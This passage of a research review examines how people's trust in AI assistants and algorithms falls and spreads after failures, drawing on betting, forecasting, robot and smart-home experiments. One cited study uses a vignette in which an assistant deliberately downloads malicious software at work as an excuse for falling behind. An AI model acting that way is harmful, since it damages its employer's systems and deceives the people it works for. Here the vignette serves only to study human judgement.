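| 3 | −0.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 84% / 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 86% / 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 80% / 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 / 5.8 | 72% / 84% |

The drop after a single mistake was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24), but that group was the smallest, with 27 people, so the test could have missed a real effect. The effect on bets grew up to five mistakes and then levelled off, while earnings kept falling.

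Participants' skill at judging the AI's answers recovered more than their willingness to bet on them. After five mistakes, they judged 90% of the late answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%, but still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with the control group's 6.8. After nine mistakes, their judgement improved from 72% to 84%, but their bets hardly changed. Overall, people seem to have relearned how to judge the AI's answers without regaining the confidence to act on their judgement, although the group with three mistakes didn't improve at judging.

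Recovery this slow is hard to explain unless participants gave failures extra weight. Suppose they were estimating how often the AI's confidence could be relied on, starting from *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and counted every normal answer as a success. After 60 normal answers, a control participant would be at 68/70, or 97%. If five of the 60 answers were confident mistakes, a participant who weighted failures and successes equally would end at 63/70, or 90%, about 7% below the control. If she counted each mistake three times, she would end at 63/80, or 79%, about 19% below. The actual late bets were 22% below the control group's. This comparison is rough, because the starting values are invented and bets are not probabilities.

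Another explanation is that participants thought the AI had changed. Ten good answers followed by five confident mistakes in a row looks like a system that sometimes goes wrong for a while. Someone who expects another bad stretch has good reason to keep her bets small, however many normal answers she has seen since.

The levelling-off doesn't fit the running estimate, under which trust would fall further with every mistake. This may partly be because participants bet on their own judgement of the answer, so they could bet heavily that the AI was wrong. After seven or nine confident mistakes in a row, some may have started betting that confident answers were wrong. If so, they would have done badly when the AI went back to normal, and the group that had seen nine mistakes did have the worst judgement straight afterwards.

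Sessions averaged 6.7 minutes, so the "long-lasting" damage in this study persisted for 45 questions over a few minutes, with no follow-up the next day. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften strong feelings of trust or mistrust. The stakes were a few cents, with gains and losses of equal size. In a further experiment, confident mistakes in one subject, mathematics or trivia, also lowered bets on the other, though by less.

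### The second failure and the third

A user is more likely to meet a failure, then some successes, then a different failure than five mistakes in a row. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) studied a mix of failures and successes like this with a one-armed robot. Each of 54 participants solved six shape puzzles with the robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot did the first puzzle without error, then failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth.

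The robot failed in one of three ways. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram should go, or failed to grip a piece and kept moving as if it were holding one. It then either showed no sign of having noticed, said that something might have gone wrong and left the participant to fix it, or named the fault and fixed anything that needed fixing.

Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. There was no detectable difference between trust after the second failure and trust after the third (*p* = 0.72). The researchers didn't ask about trust after the third and fifth puzzles, which went well, so it may have recovered each time and fallen again.

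The type of failure mattered a great deal. Participants considered freezing less severe than the other two failures, and several assumed the robot was thinking. Trust after the second and third failures depended on both the type of the current failure and the type of the one before it. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a severe failure does more damage after a mild one because it is more surprising, but their test of that combination was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19), so this remains a guess.

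Participants also trusted the robot more if it acknowledged misplacing a piece or failing to pick one up. A vague acknowledgement did about as well as a full explanation with a repair. Acknowledging a freeze made no reliable difference. Every acknowledgement included an apology, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noticing a mistake from the effect of apologizing for it. Whether the robot had acknowledged one failure still affected trust at the next.

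In the experiment, trust did not differ significantly between participants who saw three different faults and those who saw the same fault three times, though different faults might suggest that more is wrong with the robot. Participants rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind than after a repeat of the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. Only 18 people saw the same fault repeated, six for each type, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

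The weight of an assistant's failure probably depends on whether it was a slow reply or a wrong answer, and on whether the assistant caught it before the user did. A running estimate that counts every failure equally leaves out these differences. But many of an assistant's wrong answers are also harder to notice than a robot arm's failures.

### When does lower trust change what people do?

A fall in trust affects reliance only if the user no longer thinks the assistant is worth asking. Suppose a user will ask about tax as long as she expects at least 60% of the answers to be right, and she starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. If she is unbiased, her estimate falls below 60% after four failures in a row. If she weighs failures three times as heavily as successes, it falls below 60% after two.

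An observer who saw only that the tax user stopped after two failures could not tell whether she overweighted them or had less experience with the assistant to begin with. If she had started at *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, two failures of ordinary weight would have lowered her trust to 57%.

Some people would have to lose a lot of trust before they stopped using AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that errors, even consequential ones, did not significantly alter use among participants who felt that AI had made them more capable. While one participant, Rhonda, was preparing for a meeting with investors, the chatbot told her several times that a task was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She still valued it because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

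These participants are a favourable group, since people who had given up on AI after an error would be less likely to report such gains. But their accounts show that users can keep using an assistant they consider unreliable. One participant said errors couldn't break their trust in AI because they had never trusted it. In the running estimate, too, trust that is already low can't fall much further. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, a failure of ordinary weight lowers the estimate only from 20% to 18%.

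## Are machines forgiven less than people for the same mistake?

If her accountant had quoted last year's limit, the tax user might have corrected him and kept him on. To find out whether people judge machines more harshly, researchers have to show them mistakes by both machines and humans. The best-known comparison is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants.

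### Watching a forecast go wrong

In three of the studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read about past applicants' test scores, work experience and interviews, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data made predictions too. In the other two studies, participants and a model ranked US states by the number of airline passengers departing from them.

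The first study had four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the results. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Before forecasting for ten more applicants, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They got a $1 bonus for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

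Participants in every group would have earned more by choosing the model's forecasts over their own, with averages of $1.78 and $1.38 respectively. In the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't.

This was true even of people who had seen both sets of forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at those who had seen the model do better, the drop was still significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. It was not significant in the smaller airline study (*p* = 0.11), but it was in a larger repeat with 1,036 people.

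Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster from 1 to 5. Each fall in confidence in the table is the difference between the groups that saw a forecaster's results and the groups that didn't.

| Task | Human forecaster | Control group's confidence, model / human | Fall after seeing the model | Fall after seeing the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | The participant | 3.04 / 2.70 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
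| Airlines | The participant | 3.40 / 2.85 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Airlines, repeat | The participant | 3.75 / 2.92 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Applicants | Another participant | 3.30 / 3.11 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last row is the fairest test of whether people forgive a machine less than another person, because the human forecaster was a stranger and participants started with almost equal confidence in both forecasters. Confidence in the model fell about twice as far, although its errors were smaller. Confidence in the human also fell significantly, which hadn't happened when participants were judging themselves, so some of the forgiveness in the other three rows is probably people's tolerance of their own mistakes.

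In one study, participants who could earn a bonus by coming within 20 percentiles were less likely to choose the model than those who had to come within 5, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

The model in the applicant task also performed poorly. It earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, with only about 18% of its forecasts falling within 5 percentiles of the correct answer, so anyone watching it mostly saw it miss. An assistant whose recipes nearly always work would make a different impression. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage over human forecasters would win people over, and that halving the human error was not enough.

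The same reluctance seems to appear outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer forecasting errors. This is weaker evidence of aversion than laboratory results, since a firm may avoid an algorithm because of its cost or because nobody on staff can run it.

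### Why might a machine's mistake count for more?

In their 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off if she chose the new route herself, but she may be reluctant to use her GPS again if she was following its directions.

Earlier writers had proposed several reasons for this kind of difference, mostly from anecdote. One is that people want perfect forecasts and expect a machine to supply them, and another is that people think machines can't learn. An accountant who has been corrected about a limit should remember it next year, while a fixed formula will repeat the error until someone changes it. Other proposed reasons are that machines don't account for what is special about a case, or that being judged by one is dehumanising.

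Even perfectly fair users would lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake if they had expected more of the machine. Suppose a user expects a machine to be right 95% of the time (*a* = 9.5, *b* = 0.5 in the running estimate from earlier) and a person 70% of the time (*a* = 7, *b* = 3). If each makes one mistake of ordinary weight, trust in the machine falls by about 9 points, to 86%, and trust in the person by about 6, to 64%. The user still trusts the machine more, and fair updating can't reverse that order as long as the user held both opinions equally firmly and has seen the same results from each. High expectations can therefore explain why confidence in the model fell further, but not why people who had watched both forecasters so often chose the worse one.

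Some direct evidence supports the idea about learning. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung summarise earlier experiments in which bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than on a human. They cite a 2021 study as showing an exception for algorithms that can learn. It is hard to say whether an AI assistant counts as able to learn, because correcting it in one conversation may have no effect on the next, but its developer may replace the whole model a month later.

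### When do people prefer the machine?

People often start out preferring the algorithm. In experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and settled on 153 would have moved 50% of the way.

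All participants in one experiment received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others were told it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers.

| What participants estimated | Movement towards "algorithm" advice | Movement towards "people" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
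| Songs' places in next week's chart | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive one person would find another | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the matchmaking experiment. The researchers wrongly expected people to prefer human advice, by an average of 14 points. In another experiment, 75% of participants chose an algorithm as their advisor over another participant.

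The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who forecast regularly, also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because Logg and colleagues never showed participants the algorithm making a mistake. Logg and colleagues also point out that in Dietvorst's control groups, which had seen no forecasts, more people chose the model than the human. In both sets of experiments, people with no experience of the algorithm tended to favour it, but Dietvorst's participants lost that preference once they had seen its forecasts. However, Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which people continued to agree more with an "expert system" than with a human after seeing the system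 err.

The kind of task matters too. According to the summary by Longoni and colleagues, people resist automated systems for tasks they consider subjective, pleasurable or particular to themselves. They prefer automated systems for numerical estimates, when objectivity or practical usefulness matters most, and when they are worried about unfair treatment. The distinction isn't sharp, since Logg's participants preferred algorithmic advice even about romantic attraction. Tax fits both categories, because the rules are impersonal and numerical but a taxpayer may well believe that her own circumstances are unusual.

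Blame is separate from trust, and people sometimes blame machines less than they blame other people. Longoni and colleagues cite findings that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, and less negative about a brand when an algorithm caused the harm. So a person could be less angry with an assistant than with an accountant over the same wrong answer, and still be less willing to ask the assistant again.

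### An AI advisor against a human one

Most of these experiments used a bare number or a forecast, but Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisors in conversation in their fourth experiment. About 260 adults each talked to either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. The procedure was much like the first experiment's, with assigned answers and feedback after each of the five conversations, but no advisor was wrong every time.

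Across all conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Those figures include conversations in which the two agreed from the start. The next table covers only disagreements.

| Advisor | First conversation | Fifth, after a perfect record | Fifth, after a half-right record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 50% | 51% | 45% |

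The AI's record made a difference of 35 points, while the human's made a difference of 6, which was not statistically significant. A poor record therefore counted against the AI far more than against the human. Even so, participants followed an AI that had been wrong twice in four conversations about as often as a human who had never been wrong.

Only part of the fall from 83% to 55% reflects punishment for mistakes, because advisors in the first conversation were mostly arguing for the truth, which made them more persuasive. In the half-right group, where the assigned answer was equally likely to be true or false, the AI persuaded 74% of participants at the start. Compared with that baseline, its persuasion rate was 19 points lower after a half-right record and 16 points higher after a perfect one. This suggests that people treated the AI's whole record, including its successes, as more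 informative than a human's.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its past behavior a better guide to its future behavior. The human advisors may also have been unable to benefit fully from a good record, because they often knew little about the questions. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI, and one claimed that Mount Everest isn't a mile high. Feedback that such an advisor was right may not make them much more credible.

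The researchers also didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. Of those who talked to the AI, 94% recognised it, but 53% of those who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI. The humans were randomly chosen strangers, who presumably argued less well than a tax accountant would have. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to what AIs and amateurs write than about how they judge a mistake once they know who made it.

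### Does it matter which one is normal?

People may dislike mistakes by whatever is new, which in most experiments is the algorithm. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this with two invented case studies and 1,199 participants. In one, a college tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of those 30. In the other, a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

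The researchers also varied which method was the usual one. They said the usual method had been in place for ten years, was used by 85% of similar organisations and was essential to the system. After reading about the errors, participants recommended either humans or algorithms for the future. The table shows how many still recommended the one that had erred.

| Case | Usual method | Humans recommended after a human erred | Algorithms recommended after an algorithm erred |
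|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Humans | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Humans | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 7% | 31% |

When humans were the usual method, participants were far more forgiving of humans than of algorithms. When algorithms were the usual method, this difference disappeared in the admissions case and reversed in the other. But participants always judged the algorithm's errors more severely than human errors. On a six-point scale combining seriousness and concern, making algorithms the usual method shrank the gap from 0.78 to 0.31 in the admissions case and from 0.69 to 0.23 in the other. So being the usual method mainly made participants more willing to keep using the algorithm.

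This was partly reasonable, because a method that is essential to a system is hard to replace, and that is a good reason to keep it after a poor test. Tariq and colleagues can't separate that reason from simple familiarity, because their descriptions always combined the two. They also didn't register their predictions in advance, and the results didn't affect the participants.

If the finding carries over to assistants, users could be stricter on some topics than others. Most people are used to software that corrects their spelling, and many are used to asking a person about tax. A user might then overlook an assistant's spelling mistakes but stop using it over tax mistakes that were no more frequent, even leaving aside the difference in how much harm the mistakes do.

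### Does one machine's failure count against others?

A user who has had bad tax answers from ChatGPT may decide that Claude and Gemini are no good at tax either. Longoni and colleagues tested this kind of inference in 13 studies with 3,724 participants, using government systems instead of chatbots. In the first study, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

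The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Later studies covered unemployment benefits, fraud checks and consumer complaints, and found gaps of about half a point to one point. People who worked in technology also showed the effect, and it did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge.

Longoni and colleagues propose that the gap in expected failures arises because people see algorithms as an out-group, meaning a group they don't belong to. Psychologists have long found that people think members of an out-group are more alike than members of their own group. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people doing it at 4.46. In a statistical analysis, this difference in ratings accounted for most of the gap.

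Two changes to the story removed the gap. In one study, some participants read that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. They rated the second algorithm 4.64 on average, compared with 5.28 among those who hadn't read this, and their rating was no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person. In another study, the second algorithm made only a first calculation and a person made the final decision. Its rating was 4.30, about the same as for a person working alone. The effect was also weaker among people who were comfortable with new technology.

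Every participant read about a failure, so the studies don't show how much the failure itself changed anyone's mind. Participants may already have thought algorithms were worse than people at calculating benefits. Longoni and colleagues reply that a general dislike of algorithms wouldn't have disappeared when participants learned that the algorithms differed. That is a fair argument, but a comparison group that read about no failure would have settled the question.

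*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compared chatbot and human assistants, though its experiments concerned moral conduct rather than competence. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind or followed standard procedure. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally in general. The bad act raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human ones. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

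In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". They still held one AI's act against all AIs, but did not hold one human's act against all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may depend on how broad the groups are. Hardly anyone would condemn humanity because of one personal assistant, and the first experiment, which used narrower groups, showed no clear double standard. Someone deciding whether to try a second chatbot is judging a narrow group, which is closer to the first experiment.

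Users are sometimes right to treat different assistants as alike. The benefit systems in Longoni's scenarios would probably have had different builders, but two assistants that run on the same model will share many of its faults, so a wrong answer from one is evidence about the other. Most users don't know which products share a model, so they are likely to generalise too much in some cases and too little in others.

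How people describe a failure may also matter. In another study by Longoni and colleagues, some participants read that a brand, not an algorithm, had made the same mistake. Their rating for another brand was 4.21, while those who read about an algorithm gave another algorithm 5.14. Someone who thinks "Copilot got this wrong" may therefore be more willing to try a rival than someone who thinks "AI got this wrong".

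### Reading about a failure and using an assistant every day

Participants in the studies of benefit systems, admissions and malicious software read about a single failure by a system they had never used, so they had no successes to weigh against it. A regular user of an assistant may have seen hundreds of successes, and under the running-estimate model, one more failure barely changes that user's estimate. A news story about another company's chatbot presumably changes it even less than a failure the user experiences directly.

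Stories about failures probably do the most harm among people who have not yet tried an assistant and may now never see the evidence that would correct their view. Longoni's participants were less willing to apply for benefits after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. Among parents asked about a family benefit, reluctance to apply averaged 3.97 out of 7 after the algorithm's failure and 2.93 after the person's.

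First-hand successes don't cancel failures. The people who watched Dietvorst's model saw its good forecasts along with its bad ones, and those who talked to the half-right AI saw it proved right twice. Both groups still relied on the machine less than people who had seen no failures. But they had less than an hour's experience with it, and neither machine had ever been useful to them. Jones and colleagues expect that hundreds of conversations over months or years could have quite different effects. Daily use, for example, may gradually make the assistant the usual way of doing a job. If Tariq and colleagues are right, its user would then still mind its mistakes but be less inclined to replace it because of them.

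## After a failure on one topic, which other topics lose the user's trust?

The tax user stopped asking about tax and kept asking for recipes and formulas, but she could have lost trust in a different set of topics. An assistant that quotes last year's deduction limit may also be out of date on pension rules and passport fees. *Spillover* is a change in trust on one topic caused by a failure on another. She may run into the same fault on the next topic if there is too little spillover, or stop using the assistant for things it does well if there is too much.

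### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, define a quantity that describes spillover between any two questions. Suppose a user has seen assistant *f* answer question *x′* and is wondering about question *x*. The *human generalization function*,

*b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*)

is her belief, from 0 to 1, that *f* will answer *x* correctly, now that she has seen its answer to *x′*. Subtracting her earlier belief, *b*(*x* | *f*), gives the effect of what she saw. If she gave the assistant an 80% chance on a pension question, and gives it 60% after a wrong answer about tax, the effect is −20 points.

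These beliefs matter because users mostly ask a model the questions they think it can answer. Their results therefore depend on their judgement as well as on the model, unlike results on a benchmark, where every model gets the same questions.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second would do at least as well on any fixed exam. But a user might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If she then asks each model one question of every kind she trusts it with, the first gets its only question right, and the second gets two out of three.

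The second model gives her one extra right answer and one wrong one, so she is worse off with it only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps. She could also make the opposite mistake. If her first calculus question were single-variable, she might stop asking the model about calculus altogether and never discover what it does well.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections for language models, and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements.

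When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs didn't change anyone's estimate, so they call the function "sparse". Later rounds favoured pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates, so the full set of judgements is not a random sample.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs of questions would change a belief. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it correctly identified the one that did about 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60%, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 69%. Official subject labels therefore capture only part of how people group questions. One respondent, for example, grouped two questions because the answers to both could be found online, and assumed the model they were judging would do badly.

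Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer to one question would change beliefs about the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. Failures seem to affect beliefs about other questions more often than successes do, although these figures don't show how much the beliefs change. For instance, a wrong answer in chemistry was very likely to change beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change beliefs about arithmetic.

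People can generalise wrongly even between very similar questions. In a study by Vafa and colleagues, respondents who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident of a correct answer to a nearly identical puzzle. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, got the first right and the second wrong.

### Do more capable models mislead people more?

The researchers also compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. If a model got a question right, it scored *b*, the predicted belief that it would. If it got the question wrong, it scored *α* × (1 − *b*), so it scored higher when people were predicted to doubt it. The researchers then rescaled the total so that a model would score 1 if the predicted beliefs matched its results on every question.

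The weight *α* reflects the stakes. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when she is at least *α*/(1 + *α*) sure that its answer is right, which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
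| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues attribute the poor result at 99% to overconfidence. People see a capable model get something right and then expect too much of it on questions it still gets wrong.

That is plausible, but the difference was small. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers carry nearly all the weight, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those answers. That doubt averaged about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, so people were overconfident about both models and only slightly more so about GPT-4. The score also measures beliefs rather than decisions. Someone who required 99% certainty wouldn't act on an answer she thought had a 62% chance of being right.

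All eight models are long out of date, so their ranking matters little now. The finding about people is more likely to last. They generalise from one answer in fairly predictable ways, which may not match a model's real strengths. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that how people generalise could also change as they learn more about what language models can do.

### From mathematics to trivia

Dhuliawala and colleagues used a version of their betting experiment to measure how mistakes in one subject affected trust in another. The betting worked as before, but each question was now labelled as mathematics or trivia. One group of 31 people saw confident mistakes only in mathematics, and another 31 saw them only in trivia.

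Across both groups, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the mistakes and by 0.53 cents on the other subject. Both falls were statistically significant, and the spillover was 56% of the direct loss.

The labels probably helped participants keep the two subjects apart. Real questions have no labels, and many belong to several subjects. A question about paying off a mortgage early could count as finance, law or arithmetic, and a user who gets a bad answer has to decide which of these the assistant is bad at.

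The experiment probably also increased spillover by using invented facts, which left participants with only the AI's stated confidence to go by. Confident mistakes in mathematics showed them that this figure could be badly wrong, and the trivia answers came with the same kind of figure. An assistant's fluent tone may have a similar effect, since a user who catches it being confidently wrong about tax also learns not to rely on its tone when she asks about something else.

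### One faulty part among several

Human factors researchers have studied a similar question in machines with several automated parts. They distinguish *component-specific trust*, where people judge each part by its own record, from *system-wide trust*, where a failure in one part also changes people's trust in the others.

Early evidence mostly suggested that people trust each component of a system separately. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, trust in the faulty part could change without affecting trust in the others. *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process* reported that, in another simulated process, distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component.

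Later experiments with aircraft gauges found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight while doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form a single estimate of the whole system's reliability from their experience of both aids.

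Combining them this way can cause overreliance as well as disuse. Someone who averaged a perfect aid with one that was right 75% of the time would rate both at about 88%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. User B made this mistake with recipes and tax in the first section.

*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later studies in which one faulty aid among four, and then among eight, still affected how people treated the rest. These are less severe tests than a study with two gauges, where one faulty aid is half the system. In the study with eight aids, distrust spread more after false alarms than after missed faults.

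Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In the first, 94 people imagined a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the masks, and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens. In the second, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light reduced trust in devices such as the cruise control and antilock brakes.

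The only measured personal characteristic that predicted how far distrust spread was how negatively participants said they felt when automation fails. Age, gender and self-rated knowledge of automation did not predict it. Some spillover was reasonable because participants knew nothing else about the imaginary devices, and a badly maintained oxygen system is at least weak evidence of a badly maintained plane. Regular users of an assistant usually have more information to judge it by.

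### One voice or four

In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had an assistant with a different voice and name for each room. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room lights were 60% reliable, while the other rooms still worked perfectly.

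| Assistant | Room | Trust out of 100, before / after | Trials automated, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Living room | 47 / 21 | 35% / 28% |
| One voice | Other three, average | 46 / 65 | 34% / 51% |
| Four voices | Living room | 45 / 24 | 35% / 22% |
| Four voices | Other three, average | 45 / 42 | 36% / 35% |

After the living room failed, trust in the rooms that still worked rose when there was one voice but didn't change significantly when there were four. Lopez and colleagues count the rise as system-wide trust because a failure in one room was followed by a change in trust in the others. They conclude that separate voices helped people judge each room separately.

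But the other three rooms never failed, so the people with one voice moved closer to calibrated trust. Those with four voices still rated their trust in those rooms at an average of 42 out of 100. The failures in the living room may have made the other rooms look better by contrast. Participants may also have still been learning how reliable the working rooms were, though this doesn't explain why only one group's trust rose. Separate voices may keep a failure in one room from changing users' trust in the others without making that trust more accurate.

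The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the automation. Overall, they used it less in the living room and more elsewhere. So participants avoided the part that failed and kept using the rest, much as the tax user did.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that people tend to treat a system as a single unit when they are busy. Many of the studies that found this system-wide trust gave participants a hard main task, a second task or a time limit. People setting lights at their own pace had more freedom to decide which parts to use. Experience may matter too, since some of the few studies that ran over several days found component-specific trust.

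Making the parts of a system look different doesn't seem to stop distrust of one part from spreading to the others. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which one bad drone lowered trust in the others even when the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. In another, feedback on each part helped people tell the parts apart, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

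After an AI assistant fails on one topic, users could distrust it on other topics too, or only on that one. The assistant has one name and one voice, so users may think of recipes and tax as two functions of the same component and let distrust of one spread to the other. But most people use it without doing another task at the same time, and many have used it for months, which should help them form a separate opinion of it on each topic.

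### Can spillover be both sparse and broad?

Most random pairs of questions in the survey produced no change, while the betting experiment found that mistakes in one subject reduced bets on the other. These results can both hold because the survey result is about how often people change their minds, and the betting result is an average amount. If 46% of participants had cut their bets on the other subject by 1.15 cents and the rest hadn't cut theirs, the average fall would still have been 0.53 cents. The published averages don't show whether this happened, but it would fit the finding by Biswas and colleagues that most estimates don't move after feedback.

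"Sparse" is also relative, since a 46% chance of a change after one wrong answer is still high if the user has dozens of other topics. The bettors also saw several confident mistakes from the same AI, while survey respondents saw a single answer from a model they knew nothing about.

Similarity also explains part of the difference. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a household robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove in traffic. For each machine, they rated how much they trusted it to do three tasks on a seven-point scale, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and then gave the three ratings again.

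Trust changed most for tasks of the same kind as those participants had watched, but it also changed, though less, for the other kind. After the demonstrations, participants' trust in the household robot differed by an average of 0.28 points between the task they had watched and another of the same kind, and by 1.78 points between tasks of different kinds. One participant distrusted the robot with a new task because it was "highly similar to the last two failed tasks".

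Soh and colleagues built this pattern into a mathematical model that places tasks in an abstract space, with similar tasks close together. The similarity of two tasks at distance *d* is, in simplified form,

*e*<sup>−*d*²</sup>

After a first failure, the model's underlying estimate for another task shifts in proportion to this similarity. The shift is 78% of that for the failed task at a distance of 0.5, 37% at a distance of 1, and 2% at a distance of 2. Two questions drawn at random from 79 tasks will usually be far apart, so a failure on one should seldom have much effect on the other. A user's questions are probably closer together, because they come from one person's work and home life.

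In the robot study, participants' general trust in the robot correlated almost perfectly with their trust in it to do tasks like those they had just watched (0.93–0.94), but only moderately with their trust in it to do tasks of another kind (0.5–0.6). If a company asks users only how much they trust its assistant, the answers may mostly reflect whatever they last used it for.

### Topics the user has never tried

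Spillover probably lowers trust most on topics the user has rarely or never asked the assistant about. In the running estimate from earlier, suppose each tax failure counts as half a failure against every other topic. A user who has seen many good recipes might start at *a* = 95 and *b* = 5, and two tax failures would lower her trust in recipes only from 95% to 94%. If she has never asked about gardening and starts at *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the same two failures would lower her trust there from 80% to 67%.

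She would keep asking for recipes but might never try asking about gardening. From her usage log, she would seem to distrust the assistant only on tax, because that was the only topic she stopped asking about. The log would not show which topics she had decided not to try.

### How much spillover is reasonable?

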